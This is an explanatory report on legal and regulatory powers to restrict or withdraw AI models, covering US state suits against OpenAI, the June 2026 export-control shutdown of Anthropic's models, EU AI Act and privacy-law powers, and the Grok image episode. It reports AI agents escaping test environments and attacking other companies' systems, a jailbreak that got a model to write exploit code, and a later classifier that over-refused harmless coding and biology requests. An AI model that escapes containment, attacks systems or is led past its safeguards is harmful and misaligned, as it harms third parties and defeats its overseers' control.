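Florida says its courts have power over OpenAI because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including thousands in Highlands County. That is probably enough for claims about what ChatGPT did to those users, but the connection to Florida is weaker for an internal test run elsewhere that attacked a company outside the state. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him, since he lives in California.

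Even if a Florida court can hear a case against OpenAI, the US Constitution limits how far a state can control business that takes place entirely outside it. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. Farmers could still raise pigs that way and sell the meat elsewhere. A Florida order that covered only models offered to Floridians would be similar to California's ban. A ban on developing models anywhere would go much further, so an appeals court could narrow it. OpenAI could not make this objection as easily in a San Francisco court, because its headquarters are in that city.

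### Federal opposition

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant state ones". Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes how Florida's Republican leaders have still taken on AI companies. They can do so because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, although Congress can, as can a federal agency that Congress has given the authority.

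Florida and California are also relying on deception and nuisance laws that apply to every business. Those laws are harder to attack than a statute written for AI, because a federal ban on state AI rules might not cover them. Congress could still override these lawsuits with a broad enough national law. Until it does, OpenAI can use Trump's opposition as a political argument but not as a legal defence.

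### Can a judge supervise model training?

In 2025 a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it had adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president rather than the courts, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Under a similar doctrine, California's courts can decline an unfair-competition case if it would require them to do a regulator's job or set complex economic policy. The proposed freeze on five developers could lead them to do so.

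Judges sometimes supervise technology companies with expert help. Under the 2002 settlement of the federal antitrust case against Microsoft, three software experts monitored the company and had access to its source code. A court could appoint a similar group to inspect OpenAI's test environments, read its logs and report to the judge. The judge could then decide whether an agent had internet access when the order forbade it, without needing to understand how a model learns.

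Other requests would give such experts very little to measure. On 14 October eight states, led by attorneys general from both parties, filed separate suits over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. They also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Researchers have no agreed test for such alignment, so a judge who granted the request would have to choose one before anyone could tell whether OpenAI was in contempt.

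## How did the US government take two AI models offline in June 2026?

On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and by midnight nobody outside the company could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. By contrast, Florida's emergency motion against OpenAI waited more than two months for a judge. The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreigner could have access to the models, under laws that Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from hostile states. It did not require Anthropic to cut off everyone else.

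### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

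Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes from a copy. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

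Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and began negotiating. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5, although it was the weaker version. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

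### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. The export rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A French student in Boston therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5 unless they were a permanent resident.

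Many people also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned the law firm's clients that their internal tools and automated agents might be sending foreign employees' requests to the two models. Anthropic could see that a request came from an American bank but not that a Canadian employee had typed it.

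Guessing which users were foreigners would have been legally risky. If Anthropic had blocked only users abroad, letting any foreigner inside the United States keep using the models could have been a violation. Wilfully breaking US export law can carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the government can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules.

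The shutdown also gave the government roughly what it had reportedly wanted from the start. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A ban on foreigners was an odd response to a jailbreak that American criminals could also use, but export law gave Commerce a claim to authority over foreigners' access, and no comparable law let it recall a model at home. The ban led to a full shutdown because Anthropic did not know which of its users were American. A developer that had already checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans.

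The letter also left Anthropic free to let its American employees keep running both models, including in internal tests.

### How one letter can bind one company

American export controls cover "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over these items, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules. An exporter normally checks a published list to see whether an item needs a licence for a particular country. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application.

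US export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the rules treat this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and Commerce used the concept to cover foreigners inside the United States.

BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for something the published list does not restrict. These "is informed" letters bind the company at once, and BIS does not have to propose a rule or invite public comment first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The government keeps the letters private, and broader public rules often follow.

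Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

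The first ground hardly fits an order that covered every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that using this rule to require a licence for all foreigners is unprecedented.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives questioned the procedure behind the second ground in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Among their 12 questions, they asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the act requires before the government names an emerging technology. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His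 answer may hold for the military-intelligence rule, but it leaves open whether Commerce could use the emerging-technology section without the consultation and notice.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if Commerce followed the right procedure, it had to show that a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. Lawyers have considered whether Anthropic might be exporting the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

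Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export law applies most clearly to weights because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. It could also shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

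The argument for treating answers as exports is that the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The rules already cover some hacking tools, so an answer that explained how to build one might count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to make. It is also hard to argue that Anthropic has released an answer that nobody has asked for yet.

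That leaves access itself, which lets a user send a prompt and get a reply without seeing the weights or the code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. That suggests its supporters thought BIS did not already have the power.

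Commerce's best argument probably concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copied its models' abilities this way. If access lets a competitor copy what a model can do, Commerce can reasonably argue that access gives away some of the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, but giving a foreigner the machine-readable version inside the United States does not count as a deemed export under the rules. It is hard to see why the mere possibility of distillation should count for more. This reading of the rules is persuasive, although distillation may still be a serious security problem that Congress should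 address.

Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority plausible the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The case for the order looked weaker once the text was public, because the rules probably did not allow Commerce to require a licence for every foreigner who merely used the model.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, which shows that a short-lived directive can achieve its purpose and end before a judge reviews it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. This was the natural argument because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the law that courts ordinarily use to review whether an agency acted reasonably. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic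 restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

In November BIS claimed more power over remote access, this time through a published rule. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, which still had not become law, and now seemed to be claiming similar authority without it.

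The same rule removed the only listed control on AI model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The Biden administration had created that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Unless BIS writes a new rule for models, officials will have to send another private letter to repeat what they did in June.

### How serious was the flaw?

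The government and Anthropic described the same jailbreak very differently. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government also worried that some partners with access to Mythos were too close to China, a concern Semafor linked to a South Korean telecommunications company.

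Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the episode a misunderstanding. The company said the letter contained no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day. It exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this.

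Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If these findings are correct, cutting off Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

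These results are the strongest evidence in the dispute, but they come from the company under investigation. Anthropic's first statement described the jailbreak only as a way to find known flaws, and the company did not say publicly until 30 June that Fable 5 had also written exploit code. Its central claim could still be right, but these are good reasons to want an independent test.

The government had an opportunity to provide one. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw. But without seeing the evaluation,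 outsiders can't tell what risk justified an emergency order.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar power days before the letter arrived, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. This makes Anthropic's objection more credible, because he had accepted the principle before the government acted against his company.

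The House members asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the government acted, who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria, and whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. Their questions show what a fairer process might have included. A company that knows the answers can work on a repair without first having to find out what the government wants.

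### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters account of the letter.

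The most direct fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often, particularly in routine coding, and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic made commitments that went far beyond fixing one jailbreak. It would give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. The government used the dispute about two models to gain more influence over future models.

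Much of the deal remains private. The public knows about Lutnick's letters mainly through copies that journalists saw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the letter of 26 June mentioned "protocols and standards" without explaining them. The government did not publish the technical evaluation behind the order or the test that Fable 5 had to pass to return, so another developer would struggle to learn from the case how to avoid a similar letter.

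Anthropic's case still changed what other developers could expect. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month inviting developers to share advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part.

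### Other national-security powers

The president has other powers that might apply to an AI model, though none fits a shutdown much better. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used this law to stop Americans from supplying certain cloud services to Russia, so it applies to remote services more clearly than export law does. But the act protects the exchange of "informational materials" with foreigners, and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. Like export law, it would give the government little direct control over what Americans do with a model within the United States.

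A 2019 executive order under the same act deals with threats from foreign adversaries to America's communications technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the order is a poor basis for the June directive because it was designed for imports, and Fable 5 is an American product.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. This power is meant for production and is of little use for shutting down an AI system. The act's power to gather information is more relevant, and the Biden administration used it in a 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would address shutdowns more directly.

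The Defense Department also put pressure on Anthropic as a customer. Early in 2026 it wanted a version of Claude without guardrails against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Some accounts date the label to February, while Fortune (2026) dates it to March. Anthropic sued in March. The label was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

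This history led some people to suspect that Commerce was punishing Anthropic in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them a reason when he celebrated the export directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and it settled with Anthropic in less than three weeks, which would be surprisingly quick if the aim was to punish the company. The public evidence isn't enough to establish Lutnick's motives.

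The two disputes show that officials can use national-security powers to loosen a developer's restrictions as well as tighten them. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to remove safeguards, and a few months later Commerce acted against it because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. Anthropic could not have satisfied both departments just by making its models safer.

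## Which regulators can restrict, block or withdraw an AI system?

The US Commerce Department had to interpret a trade law broadly to take Anthropic's models offline. The European Union has a law written for AI, the 2024 AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but as of early December no public report showed that it had ordered a withdrawal. Data-protection authorities have stopped several AI services, sometimes within days, under an older privacy law not written for chatbots.

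### From a question to a recall

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Act classes the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these developers must address, including hacking, chemical and biological attacks, and loss of control.

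If the AI Office suspected that one of these developers could not contain its agents, it would probably start by asking for information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it can demand the developer's safety documents and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is obeying the law. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible if the answer is misleading.

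The AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92* if the answers are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the Commission's procedural rules of 20 July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, it can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing. METR's investigators, by contrast, looked only at the week OpenAI had asked about.

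Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. Finally, it can tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A recall goes further than a withdrawal because it also aims to disable copies that customers already have.

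Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand risk reduction, but it can demand a withdrawal without one if withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

Developers must comply with these measures, even though the AI Act says the Commission may "request" them. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

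But the Commission cannot itself switch a model off. A rich developer could refuse to comply, pay the fine and carry on, at least until the Commission fined it again. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but only in a passage about setting the amount of a penalty. It does not clearly give the Commission the power to impose them.

Fining also takes time, because the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

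In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, plus an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. This could be the EU's most useful power over a dangerous release, but it may also be the easiest to challenge, because none of the four articles mentions interim measures. The Commission adopted the July rules under provisions that let it settle the "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, so a developer could argue that it had given itself a power that legislators had not granted.

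The Commission can also settle a case through negotiation. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and reopen the case if the developer breaks them. Anthropic made similar promises to the Commerce Department in June, but European officials would have a published procedure for accepting and enforcing such promises.

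### What the Commission has done so far

Before August, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a model specialised in cybersecurity, but by then four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing advanced models from both companies, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The new powers may have helped, but the companies might have given access without them.

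The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents model developers in dealings with the office.

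One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other set concerned safety, including outside evaluations, protection against theft or misuse, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety questions, though Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed they included some of the most advanced developers.

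Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 91, however, requires a model's developer to supply the information.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission "without undue delay". In September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had posted the messages on the German wiki. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Commission said OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported promptly.

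A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its agents' attack on RubyGems (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). That may not have violated the AI Act, which defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent quietly enters a computer and damages nothing, the intrusion may not qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that developers had to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but might not have to report future ones.

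On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' claims.

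In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission showed in July that it will penalise large American companies, when it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers what the agents did, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

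### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

Many of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Without this exclusion, a university would have to satisfy regulators before trying out an idea. But the exclusion may also cover a developer whose unreleased model attacks someone else's computers.

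According to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a closed environment, so a court might well decide that an agent's accidental escape into Hugging Face's servers doesn't count as such testing.

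A more promising argument is that the exclusion ends when the developer releases the model. Anthropic was already selling Claude Haiku 4.5 when the model sent the false murder tip to Philadelphia, so that test did not take place "prior to" release. The Hugging Face attack is more complicated because the unreleased research model acted with other models. The Commission would have a better claim over any of those others that Europeans could already use.

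The Act may also cover some unreleased models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides. His most persuasive argument for coverage relies on the distinction between a model and a system, which combines a model with tools and permissions. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use in the EU.

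If OpenAI gave its staff in Dublin an unreleased agent that writes code, the Act would already apply to the model inside it, on Pistillo's reading. The Commission's guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields.

But the same recital excludes models that a developer uses before release only for research, development or prototyping. It also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A one-off hacking test of a research model in California fits the first exclusion quite easily, even though it is riskier than having an agent do office work every day, which would be hard to fit into either exclusion.

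The Act can also cover systems outside Europe if their output is used in the EU. The Commission could argue that the agents' edits to a German wiki were output used in Germany. OpenAI could answer that it never intended to supply them there, and another recital suggests that this intention matters.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, withdrawing a model from the market would not stop its developer from testing it. To make a test safer, the Commission would have to require the developer to reduce the risk, for example by cutting the test environment off from the internet. It would need to evaluate the model before requiring this, and the developer might object that the Act did not yet cover the model.

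The Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The Hugging Face attack took place three weeks before the Commission gained that power, so OpenAI could object that any fine for it would be retroactive.

### How privacy law has stopped chatbots

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets national authorities order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot processes personal data whenever users write about themselves or other people. An order to stop processing Italians' data, for example, would effectively prevent a company from offering them a chatbot.

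Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against Replika, an AI companion, on 2 February 2023. It said the app had no real age check and gave children unsuitable replies. Around the same time, Replika's American developer, Luka, removed erotic role play for users worldwide, though it is unclear whether the order was the reason. The Garante conditionally suspended the ban in June. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the new age check still had flaws.

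The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users the next day. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published clearer notices, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

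OpenAI could comply in weeks because it knew what it had to do and none of these changes required retraining the model. Anthropic had much less information about what it had to do when it received the Commerce Department's first letter in June 2026. A privacy notice is also much easier to fix than an agent that escapes its test environment.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years, so the emergency order had achieved its purpose long before the court ruled on the fine.

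An order is much less effective against a company that does not accept the regulator's authority. In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had downloaded it could reportedly still use it.

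South Korea had more success because DeepSeek cooperated. In February 2025 the company suspended new downloads there after the privacy regulator raised concerns. The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending what users typed, without their consent, to a company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped doing this, and downloads resumed in April.

Italy would now find it harder to repeat its action against ChatGPT. When a company has its European headquarters in one EU country, that country's data protection authority normally leads. OpenAI made Ireland its European base under these rules in February 2024, so other authorities would have to act through the Irish one or justify an urgent measure, which can last up to three months.

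The Irish authority has shown that privacy law can affect training as well as a finished product. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop Musk's platform X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and made the commitment permanent the next month. Grok's development continued without some of the data.

Regulators could also use privacy law against agents that break into computers. If an agent copied patient records from a hospital in Milan, a regulator could order the developer to stop using the records and delete them. The regulator would have a much weaker basis for ordering changes to an agent that had damaged a factory's software without accessing personal data.

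### Grok and the many authorities

In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok was responding to users' requests, unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which acted autonomously. This made the regulators' task easier, because they could say exactly what they wanted stopped and xAI could block the requests.

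Authorities in several countries responded at almost the same time:

| Date in 2026 | What authorities did | What X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India demanded action within 72 hours; French ministers reported images to prosecutors | |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission told X to preserve its documents about Grok | |
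| 9 January | | Limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X | |
| 14 January | California announced an investigation | Said Grok on X would stop editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
| 16 January | California sent its cease-and-desist letter | |
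| 23 January | Malaysia restored access | |
| 26 January | The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act | |
| 1 February | Indonesia restored access on conditions | |
| 3 February | French police searched X's Paris office | |

The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came after the first change, so they can't have caused it, though X may have feared that a block was coming. California's letter came two days after the second change, so it did not cause that change, but it may have put pressure on xAI to keep the restriction.

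The actual cause of the changes is much harder to identify. X limited the feature to subscribers on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, but India and the Commission had also contacted it by then. The second change followed two national blocks and a formal British investigation, and came on the day California announced its own investigation. American senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. Removal could have hurt X more than any of the regulators' actions that month.

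X said it would also block users from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing in countries "where it's illegal". This suggests that the company was worried about the law as well as its reputation. But a company has little reason to say which threat worked, since any regulator could then use the same threat. Investigators would need to see internal messages to find out.

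The changes also worked less well than X's announcement implied, so an authority that took it as settling the matter would have been misled. Reuters reporters later gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked it to sexualise the people in them, often warning that the person had not agreed. In the first round of tests, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests.

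A block is the fastest of these instruments because officials don't need the company's cooperation. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off most of their users from Grok almost at once, although people could get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. But a block in Malaysia does not protect Malaysian women from someone in Texas who has their photographs and can still use Grok. To protect them, the company has to change the product everywhere, and a block helps bring that about only if the company wants to return to the market.

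Ofcom and the Commission took longer, but they can impose much larger penalties. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both can demand internal documents, which may be the best way to find out whether X considered the danger before launching the feature.

The French case is the only criminal investigation among them. Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since July 2025 and extended the case to cover Grok's sexual images, including those of children. They summoned Musk for a voluntary interview in April. Searching a company's office may yield evidence that it would not have handed over, but does not stop its chatbot from generating more such images.

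In March a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. That is far more than California could seek from OpenAI for disobeying an unfair-competition injunction. The Amsterdam judge could write a clear order because a recognisable kind of image is easier to describe than a safe AI agent.

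Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, Help Net Security reports. The ban took effect 11 months after Grok's images appeared, but it means regulators will no longer have to rely on platform or privacy law in similar cases.

### Blocking in Britain

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can go beyond fines and ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service. If that would not be enough, the court can order internet providers and app stores to block it. In urgent cases, the court can make a temporary order before Ofcom finishes its investigation. Apart from a proposed emergency power over AI, this is the closest thing Britain has to a general power to cut off an online service.

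No known order under the Act has blocked an AI system, but in November 2025 Ofcom used its power under the Act to fine Itai Tech £50,000. The company had failed to check the ages of visitors to its "nudification" site, which used AI to undress people in photographs.

The Grok episode exposed a gap in the Act, which covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which people share content with each other. It clearly covers X, because users posted Grok's images there. But a chatbot that talks to one user at a time may fall outside the Act if it doesn't search the web or produce pornography. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the law to all chatbots. Even then, Ofcom's task would be to protect people from harmful content. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers without showing anyone such content would not fit that task well.

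### Suspension in China

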